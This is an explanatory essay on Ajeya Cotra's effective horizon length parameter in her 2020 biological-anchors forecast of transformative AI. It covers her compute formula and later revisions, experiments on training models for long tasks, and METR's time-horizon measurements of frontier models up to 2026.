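# Ajeya Cotra's effective horizon length and whether long-horizon skills need long-horizon training

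## The horizon parameter in Cotra's 2020 forecast

Effective horizon length measures how much experience a learning system must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. For example, someone balancing a pole on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was sound. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, put the gap between those two at up to a factor of a hundred million.

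*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the effective horizon length as one factor in estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty about the anchors she relied on most, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. If an AI can learn to run a research project only by attempting many long projects, training takes much more computation than if practice on short tasks is enough.

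### How models learn from feedback

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, developers run it on data, score the output, and have an algorithm slightly adjust the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this many times. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

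Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each prediction is scored, so feedback is about as frequent as it could be. In reinforcement learning, the model takes a series of actions, and a program adds up the reward over one bounded attempt, or episode, such as a game of StarCraft or a try at a programming problem. If the only reward comes at the end, the training algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. This problem, called credit assignment, is hard because thousands of actions may share a single result, a win or a loss. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the longest chains of reasoning in recent models provide less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

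### Three things called a horizon

Writers on AI use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities. Effective horizon length is a property of a learning problem. A time horizon measures an AI's ability. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation that devised this measure, warned that it describes how much serial human labour the AI can replace, not how long the AI can work alone. A job that takes a programmer four hours counts as four hours even if the model finishes it in ten minutes. Goal horizon describes a model's motives, specifically how far in the future its intended outcomes lie.

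A model's horizon can be long in one of these senses and short in another. A model trained almost entirely on predicting the next token, with feedback every second or so, may still complete tasks that take a person an hour, and an agent that works for days might aim only for a good score on its current task. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote "AI 2027", connects the first two senses, while noting that the definitions differ. According to the post, AI systems are weak at long tasks because companies train them mostly on short ones, which are cheap to run and easy to grade. This is a hypothesis about how the training horizon affects the task horizon, and using the word "horizon" for both is not evidence for it.

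### The definition and the formula

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a slightly altered version performs better or worse than the original. It increases when true signals of success are sparse, when substitute signals are noisy or biased, when consequences take a long time to play out or depend on chance, and when rare inputs matter a lot.

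She then put the quantity into a product:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second, which for text is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. This unit allows models to be compared with humans regardless of how fast they run. A model that reads 4,000 words a second processes about a thousand subjective seconds of text per second of clock time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 subjective years of text. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain.

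H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per sample.

P is the number of parameters, which she derived from F. Networks of the time performed roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter on each pass, and she expected a model working at human speed to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. She divided F by about 30 to get 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

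The number of samples the model needs is K × P^α, where K and α are constants that she estimated from earlier training results. The exponent α sets how fast that number grows with model size. At her value of about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples. Multiplying operations per second by seconds per sample and by the number of samples gives the total number of operations.

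A small case shows the formula at work. Cotra considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10^11 operations per subjective second, at least 3 billion parameters and a K of 1,700. That makes about 6.5 × 10^10 samples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. (Her printed sum has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the total fits 3 billion.)

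Readers had trouble with the units. One commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the definition describes an amount of data, but Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, and the formula uses subjective seconds per sample. Data can be converted into seconds by asking how long a brain takes to process it, but the commenter thought this conversion had to be taken on faith. The definition, which is based on small changes to the model, also seemed to the commenter far from what the formula required.

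A sample is easier to understand as the stretch of experience that yields one usable piece of feedback. Cotra gave this plainer account in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. One sample might be a single word for a model that predicts text, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a hard maths problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. In the extreme case of evolution, it is an animal's life, and the feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

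In the same interview she separated horizon from noise. Suppose an image classifier receives its score only when a coin lands heads. It needs more images, but it can process them side by side, because no answer depends on the one before. Making coffee is the reverse: the result may be perfectly clear, but the steps have to happen in order before there is any result to judge. Extra rewards along the way can shorten that wait, and more parallel data cannot. This is narrower than the 2020 definition, under which noise lengthens the horizon too. Cotra singled out the serial part because she was willing to assume that existing tasks already had a typical amount of noise in them, but not a typical length. Lengths were rising. Atari agents in 2015 trained with settings under which rewards more than about 7 seconds away counted for little, and by 2020 the corresponding figure for agents playing the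 strategy games Dota and StarCraft was 5 to 10 minutes. (Her report has about two minutes for OpenAI's Dota agent.)

Cotra took the exponent α = 0.8 largely from scaling results that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results, named after a language model, which implied that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) acknowledged that this makes α equal to 1. With K unchanged, the new exponent would multiply the samples needed for a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters by nearly 800, though anyone refitting α would refit K as well. Whether this delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI depends on what the forecaster holds constant. Cotra's method uses the brain to fix the size of the model, so needing more data increases the training compute required. A forecaster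 who instead fixes a level of performance and looks for the least compute needed to reach it should conclude that the same discovery reduces the requirement, and a reader of the update objected on roughly those grounds.

### Short, medium and long horizons

Nobody could measure H for a system that did not exist, so Cotra divided the plausible range into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand. Within each band she used a log-uniform distribution, under which a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 seconds. The weight on each band is her probability that the band correctly describes the compute required.

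| Anchor | Range of H (subjective time) | Median H | Weight | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 20% | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10^6 seconds (1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours | 30% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 seconds (32 years) | 1 year | 15% | 10^38 FLOP |

The report gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long band. This must be an error, because a band that spans a factor of 1,000 and has a median of one year has to start at 10^6 seconds, the figure Epoch AI uses. Cotra gave another 25% of the weight to anchors based on a human lifetime, the genome and all of evolution, and the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

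The case for the long band came mainly from meta-learning, which means training a model to become good at learning new skills. The case for shorter horizons rested on more arguments. Trainers can reward behaviour that is likely to pay off later without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. They can also train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may generalise from small cases to large ones on their own, as the rules of arithmetic do. Cotra thought that even a customer-service model would probably have a horizon much shorter than a call, because much of what it must learn is how to write sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

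Real training mixes timescales, so a few long samples can dominate the average. If 99% of samples last a second and 1% last a year, the average is more than three and a half days, and the long samples account for nearly all the computation. Cotra initially leaned towards the view that training needs some such share of long samples. On a rival view, a model learns almost everything it needs from next-token prediction and the rest from a little further training, which keeps the average short. She also modelled an intermediate case with timescales from one second to a billion seconds, in which a fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next one up, and so on. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. She ended up very uncertain which of the three views was right, and reported that differing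 intuitions about this drove much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

### What the parameter does to the forecast

The following figures are illustrative. Take F as 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and the number of samples as 10^13, a round number not far from the median of 22 trillion that one commenter attributed to the report. Only H varies:

- H = 1 second gives 10^29 FLOP.
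- H = 32 seconds gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.
- H = 9 hours gives about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.
- H = 1 year gives about 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

Cotra's own medians are higher, by factors of roughly 3, 10 and 30, because she combined probability distributions for the terms instead of single round numbers. Even the cheapest item in the list would have cost a trillion dollars at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so the forecast depends on how fast compute prices fall and algorithms improve.

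The middle of each band is a thousand times higher than the middle of the one before it, or about ten doublings. Suppose hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the computation required every 3 years, and spending stays fixed. Hardware then contributes 0.4 doublings a year and algorithms 0.33, so ten doublings take about 14 years, and going from the short band to the long one takes about 27. Cotra instead assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap. Until spending reaches that cap, ten doublings take about 8 years.

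Cotra's headline median for transformative AI was 2050. One reader, using a version of the model with some other changes, put all the weight on the short horizon and got 2041, about ten years earlier than before.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would run at about 30% a year, but it ran at about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. At that pace, with hardware improving as before and spending still fixed, a thousandfold gap closes in about five years. An error of a factor of a thousand in H therefore changes the forecast date by less than it seemed to in 2020.

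### The assumption of linear growth

This arithmetic assumes that the training data required grows linearly with H, so that doubling the effective horizon doubles the data. A LessWrong reader of the draft asked where "linearly" came from. The reader suspected that effective horizon length was the optimal batch size, the number of samples worth processing together before each update, and expected its relation to total data to be less simple. The reader suggested spreading the uncertainty over several functional forms. If the data requirement grew with the square root of H, a horizon a thousand times longer would require about 32 times as much data; if it grew with the square, it would require a million times as much.

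Cotra agreed that the uncertainty about functional form was a big deal. She said it had implicitly led her to give more weight both to the short-horizon anchor and to the possibility that all her anchors were too low. She did predict that training compute would grow linearly with horizon length in clean artificial cases, which bears on later training experiments. For example, she expected that inserting a blank screen or a frame of static between every two normal frames of an Atari or StarCraft game would double the training compute.

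In that example, training compute grows linearly with the length of the game almost by construction. The player faces the same decisions as before and presumably needs about as many games to learn them, but each game has twice as many frames to process. A long task in the real world contains more decisions than a short one, which makes it harder to tell which of them produced the final result, so training may require more episodes as well as longer ones. Long tasks also tend to contain stages that a trainer can score separately, which tends to reduce the number of episodes needed.

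*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites some theoretical support for linear growth. In some reinforcement learning results, longer tasks need proportionally more samples because the estimates of how to adjust the parameters become noisier. The essay is still sceptical about forecasting with the rule, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks by transferring skills from other tasks or building a curriculum that runs from easy cases to hard ones. Multiplying by the full length of the long task then overstates the compute needed. The rule might still hold within each phase of training, with pretraining at a horizon of one token and later phases at longer ones, but the Epoch researcher had not tested that.

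## Training experiments that vary the length of tasks

Cotra's long-horizon anchor depends on two claims: that training directly on long tasks takes more compute, roughly in proportion to their length, and that training on short tasks cannot replace it. Each claim needs its own test, because training on long tasks could take more compute and still be unnecessary.

### The digit-labelling experiment

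*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports an early controlled test of the claim about training compute. The agent looks at a handwritten digit, picks a label, and immediately receives a reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. The program then picks another digit at random, regardless of what the agent did. The task is short, but the researchers lengthened it artificially by changing how the training algorithm assigns credit.

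In reinforcement learning, the discount rate sets how much a later reward counts towards an earlier action. Hilton and colleagues set this rate to 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon h from 1 to 256. At h = 1 the rate is zero, and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256 the rate is about 0.992, and a reward that arrives 128 digits later counts for more than a third of its value. This extra credit is all noise, because the label for one digit cannot affect the next.

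The noise makes training slower. The algorithm estimates from a batch of attempts which way to adjust the parameters. This estimate is called the gradient, and its variance measures how much it scatters from one batch to the next. For this kind of task, Hilton and colleagues derived the approximation

gradient variance ≈ Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the variance inherent in the task and Π comes from misplaced credit, and neither depends on h. The second term is zero at h = 1 and then grows almost linearly. Making the batch c times larger cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

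To check this, they trained image networks, the largest 512 times the size of the smallest, and counted how many digits each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely fit an affine function of h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons the count fell as h rose, which they suspected was caused by a fault in their training settings.

Because of the fixed amount, the number of samples needed grows less than proportionally with the horizon, whereas Cotra's formula simply multiplies by the horizon. For example, if a task needed 100,000 samples at h = 1 and 1,000 more for each further unit of h, raising h to 256 would require about 3.6 times as many samples, and raising it to 10,000 would require about 100 times as many. Doubling the horizon would come close to doubling the number of samples only when h was around 10,000. Hilton and colleagues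 thought it unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" also reports that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the strategy game Dota 2 as on labelling digits with a horizon length of h = 1. It gives longer horizons as a plausible reason, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. For example, labelling digits never requires exploration, because the agent's answers don't affect which digits it sees and each answer is scored immediately.

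### When success becomes too rare to learn from

In most long tasks, one bad step can prevent the agent from earning any reward. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent and cannot be corrected, it completes a 64-step task about 0.1% of the time (0.9^64). At 99% per step, it completes the task about 53% of the time.

If the trainer rewards only complete success, the weaker agent has almost nothing to learn from, because about three-quarters of batches of 256 attempts would contain no success. Many current algorithms compare each attempt with the average for its group, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no useful feedback. On an eight-step version of the task, the same agent would succeed 43% of the time and get useful feedback from nearly every batch.

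Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) showed in *h1* that, in a simplified model, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the success rate. Training only on full-length tasks therefore requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the trainer starts with short tasks and lengthens them only once the model is reliable, the batch size needs to grow only linearly, and the total number of samples grows polynomially. Rewarding every correct step has much the same effect.

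In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind language models. It could already perform each step and only had to learn to chain them. They proved that rewarding the final answer is enough to teach short chains, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths overcomes this if each length is not much longer than the one before, because progress on easier problems makes the next ones learnable. If the gaps between lengths are big, performance stalls for long periods and then improves abruptly.

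This exponential growth applies to a model that starts with little chance of success. A pretrained language model often starts with a better chance, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found slower growth in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They gave language models logic puzzles in which a chain of rules leads from facts about an imaginary character to one of several candidate conclusions. They varied the depth of the proof and the richness of the logic separately, and rewarded only the final choice. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. The exponent was 1.05 for simple "if-then" rules and rose to 2.60 when the puzzles also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

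With an exponent of 1.05, doubling the depth roughly doubles the training, as Cotra assumed. With an exponent of 2.60, it multiplies the training by six. Part of the difference is probably that when a conclusion can depend on several premises, the proof gets wider as it gets deeper, so the model has many more inferences to make. Linear growth therefore fits the simplest case fairly well but underestimates the training needed for the richer ones, at least over the depths that Wang and colleagues tried.

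In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated length in a different way, by giving agents tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions success required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, which they attributed to the difficulty of exploration and credit assignment. According to a summary by labindex, an index of AI papers, they mainly used the open model Qwen3-1.7B and checked the results on a 4-billion-parameter model. An unstable run may never reach the target, so a formula that multiplies compute by task length can produce an estimate for training that would not work at all.

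### Starting short and building up

Training directly on long tasks is expensive and sometimes fails. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Epoch researcher Pablo Villalobos pointed to curricula and transfer as ways around this. Villalobos also doubted that anyone could measure H well enough to forecast with it, since even expert teams had probably mismeasured the simpler exponents that relate data to model size. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback in far less than months, but nobody knows how to divide that job into short feedback loops or how much each one matters. Villalobos tentatively leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long tasks into short learning problems, for example through language-model pretraining.

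The *h1* experiments tested a curriculum directly. Motwani and colleagues chained school maths problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for the last answer in the chain. The curriculum had five stages of 200 training steps each, going from single problems to chains of five. The comparison runs used the same amount of compute. The table gives the percentage of chains that each version solved.

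| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

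Training on single problems barely helped the model with long chains, and training on the longest chains alone made it worse at them. The curriculum nearly tripled the model's accuracy on chains of four and five problems. It also raised accuracy on chains of eight, which the model had not trained on, but only from 0% to 2.2%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school maths competition, the score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

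The random mix did badly even though it covered every length from one to five. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' prediction that a model trained on a smooth mixture of lengths will learn them in order. Their theorem assumes that the model has already mastered the individual steps, and it guarantees progress eventually, but not within a fixed budget. Either limitation might explain the difference.

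Motwani and colleagues then tested how many long examples the curriculum needed. They kept the total number of examples fixed, shifted the balance towards short chains, and trained each stage until accuracy stopped improving. With a mild shift, the final model did as well as one trained on equal numbers of each length, but it had to process more tokens. Developers can thus make up for a shortage of long examples by using more compute, which helps when long tasks are hard to collect or grade. However, the cost of the extra compute may offset any money saved by collecting less long-task data.

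The model in *h1* practised on long chains built from short problems. A version that practised only on single problems gained almost nothing on long chains. The experiment therefore supports Villalobos on curricula, but it doesn't show that short-horizon training is enough without some long practice.

### Training short and running long

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, kept the training attempts short. Their model works on a maths problem for a while, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the full working and continues from the summary. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a budget of 16,000 tokens during training, then let it repeat the cycle many more times at test time. On the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a maths competition, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, which is 32 times the training budget. Wu and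 colleagues reported that earlier methods that lengthened ordinary reasoning stopped improving at about three or four times the training length.

The method works because each cycle resembles those the model was trained on, however long the whole process has lasted. Wu and colleagues also stored summaries from earlier cycles and trained the model to continue from them, which gave it training on the middle of long attempts without generating each attempt in full. Maths suits this approach well because each cycle can produce a complete answer for a program to check, and a bad cycle only wastes time. Starting again is harder for a company that has hired the wrong people or a laboratory that has used up its samples.

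Kim and colleagues instead shortened the task, either by letting the agent use macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, or by dividing the goal into subgoals. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training and better performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained with these shorter horizons could often handle longer versions without further training. This is direct evidence that short-horizon training can produce long-horizon competence, although the decision rules in these tasks stay the same at every length.

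In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a case where transfer failed. Their agents transformed tables by calling software tools to sort rows, filter them or select columns. At each step the agent saw the tables produced so far and chose between two proposed calls, one of them correct. After training on correct actions from four-step workflows, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 20 of 20 new four-step workflows, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. When they trained the same model on sixteen-step workflows, it completed 17 of 20 at that length.

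Much of the failure came from what the model could see. Tables accumulate as a workflow proceeds, and when the researchers hid the contents of all but those needed for the next action, the model with four-step training completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. Hiding the other tables also reveals which one matters, so the researchers separated the two effects by naming the relevant table but leaving everything visible. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step workflows. With the same hint and the other contents hidden, it completed 19. Clutter alone doesn't fully explain the failures either, because adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step workflows lowered completions only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

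The experiment provides little evidence about credit assignment, since the trainers supplied the right action at every step. It also doesn't show whether larger models would fail in the same way. Nie and colleagues trained models with 8 and 27 billion parameters on the workflows, but tested each only at the length it was trained on. Their 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows without any workflow training, which suggests that the weakness may mainly affect small models.

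One experiment tested whether the largest model's skills transferred to longer tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. After training only on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not explain the drop. A model trained on a mix of short and longer tasks completed 27 of 90 attempts across all lengths, while the one trained only on short tasks completed 46.

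### Reliability over many steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) develops an optimistic reading of the per-step calculation above. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Gains that look tiny on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of task a model completes. Short-horizon training could raise METR's time horizons in this way without any training on long tasks.

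To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, even the best open model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as good at the first step.

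Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and using a larger model did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100.

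None of these models had practised adding up hundreds of numbers from a made-up dictionary, so the result favours the view that the ability to carry out long tasks can come from general improvements. But it does not show that short training was sufficient, because reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning on long written solutions, and some of their gains may have come from the length of that practice.

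The *h1* results also show that accuracy on single problems does not fully explain accuracy on chains. Before further training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues concluded that carrying results forward is a separate skill that a model cannot learn from isolated problems. Chaining also changes the numbers in the later problems, which may have made some of them harder, but training on single problems hardly narrowed the gap.

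### What toy tasks leave untested

Most of these experiments supply much of the plan. The *h1* prompts list the problems in order, the dictionary task names the next word to look up, and the table workflows offer two actions. Macro actions and subgoals come from a designer who already understands the task. In the logic puzzles of Wang and colleagues, the model has to find the proof itself, but the prompt contains every fact and rule it needs. By contrast, someone running a research project has to decide which questions to ask and when to abandon one.

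Experiments with web agents suggest that a tight limit on the number of actions can hurt performance when a task requires exploration. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), an agent limited to five actions learned quickly and then got worse with more training. Agents with higher limits learned more slowly but did better on a content-management site that required exploration. On a Reddit-style forum, the limit made little difference. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar difference between tasks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but made training unstable and lowered performance on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

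Feedback in nearly all of this work is also fast and dependable, because a program can check the answer as soon as the attempt ends. Some developers have begun to train on tasks where even one attempt takes a long time. *KLong* (2026) describes tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Its developers considered it infeasible to run reinforcement learning on these tasks from start to finish, so they began with short time limits and raised them in stages. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, describes a wider move from rewarding the final outcome towards crediting individual steps. Crediting steps makes training easier, but it requires knowing which steps were good. The trainer may not know that in a project whose value becomes clear only after a year, and none of these experiments has tried to train a model under those conditions.

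## Cotra's revised forecasts and the record of frontier models

By August 2022, when she published her two-year update, Cotra doubted that the first transformative models would need much training on long tasks. In 2020 she had expected long horizons mainly because of meta-learning. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that developers might have to teach this by making the model learn many skills from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new type of maths. Each training sample would then cover the whole process of learning a skill. Without some clever shortcut, she expected the effective horizon length to be about as long as a person takes to learn the average skill in the set. This raised her median estimate of the effective horizon length to several subjective hours.

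### Why Cotra shortened her timelines

Cotra's change of mind was not based on finding that meta-learning takes little compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but she counted this as a very short learning problem because a person would see the same pattern almost at once. She said she would be more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

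In 2020 Cotra pictured transformative AI as a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, because those systems could then help build AI that automates the rest of science. For example, if AI researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year.

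Coding also suits short-horizon training. Developers can draw on public code, companies' private code and recordings of programmers' keystrokes. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code itself, while a biology paper leaves out a lot of the thinking and experimenting that went into it. Cotra concluded that coding models might greatly accelerate AI research while doing tasks similar to those in their training data and learning new things inefficiently, and that efficient learning could come later. One reader objected that researchers' labour might not be the bottleneck, since compute limits many AI experiments.

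She also added an anchor she called "GPT-N", for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its effective horizon length is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor. The new anchor allows for some reinforcement learning, as long as this needs far less data than pretraining.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. Shorter horizons explain only part of this change. She also raised, nearly tenfold, her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, and she now expected early AI systems to attract more investment and speed up research.

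### The disagreement over transfer

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Cotra compared forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Cotra's median estimate was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, while Kokotajlo's was 4 years and Erdil's was 40.

Kokotajlo expected a large amount of short-horizon training to work with a "cherry on top" of long-horizon training. As a rough guess, he suggested 100 trillion samples of predicting the next moment and at most 100 million samples of tasks lasting a million seconds. If a short sample lasts one second, the short samples total 10^14 subjective seconds, and the long ones total at most the same. The long tasks would therefore at most double the training compute and raise the average horizon to about two seconds. If all 100 trillion samples had to be long, training would take a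 million times as much compute as the short samples alone. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore depends on a model needing few long samples once it has learned from the short ones.

Cotra largely agreed by then. She said that language models trained on short horizons, plus some tinkering, now looked like the default route to transformative AI. But she thought in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its parameters, was poor and not improving much. She therefore expected developers to need larger models and more engineering to make up for it. Kokotajlo asked why it had to get much better, and said he would bet that GPT-4 was already far better at it than GPT-3.

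Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected models to get much better over the next few years at transfer learning, such as training on one genre of video game and then learning another very quickly. Weak transfer was one of Erdil's main reasons for doubting that AI would soon speed up the economy or AI research. Cotra thought developers could get around it by training models directly on machine-learning engineering. All three said that a big improvement in transfer would shorten their timelines substantially.

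### How METR measures progress

The best-known record of what models have since managed is METR's series of time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

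probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

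OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

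The figure for Opus 4.6 was already uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks were excluded. Counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change strictly improved its results. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole fitted curve, which raised the estimate at the long end.

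The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's original long-run estimate was one doubling every six to seven months, so it predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Growth has been faster since 2024. At one doubling every four months, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to 167 hours by about May 2027.

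Even so, equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR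 asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

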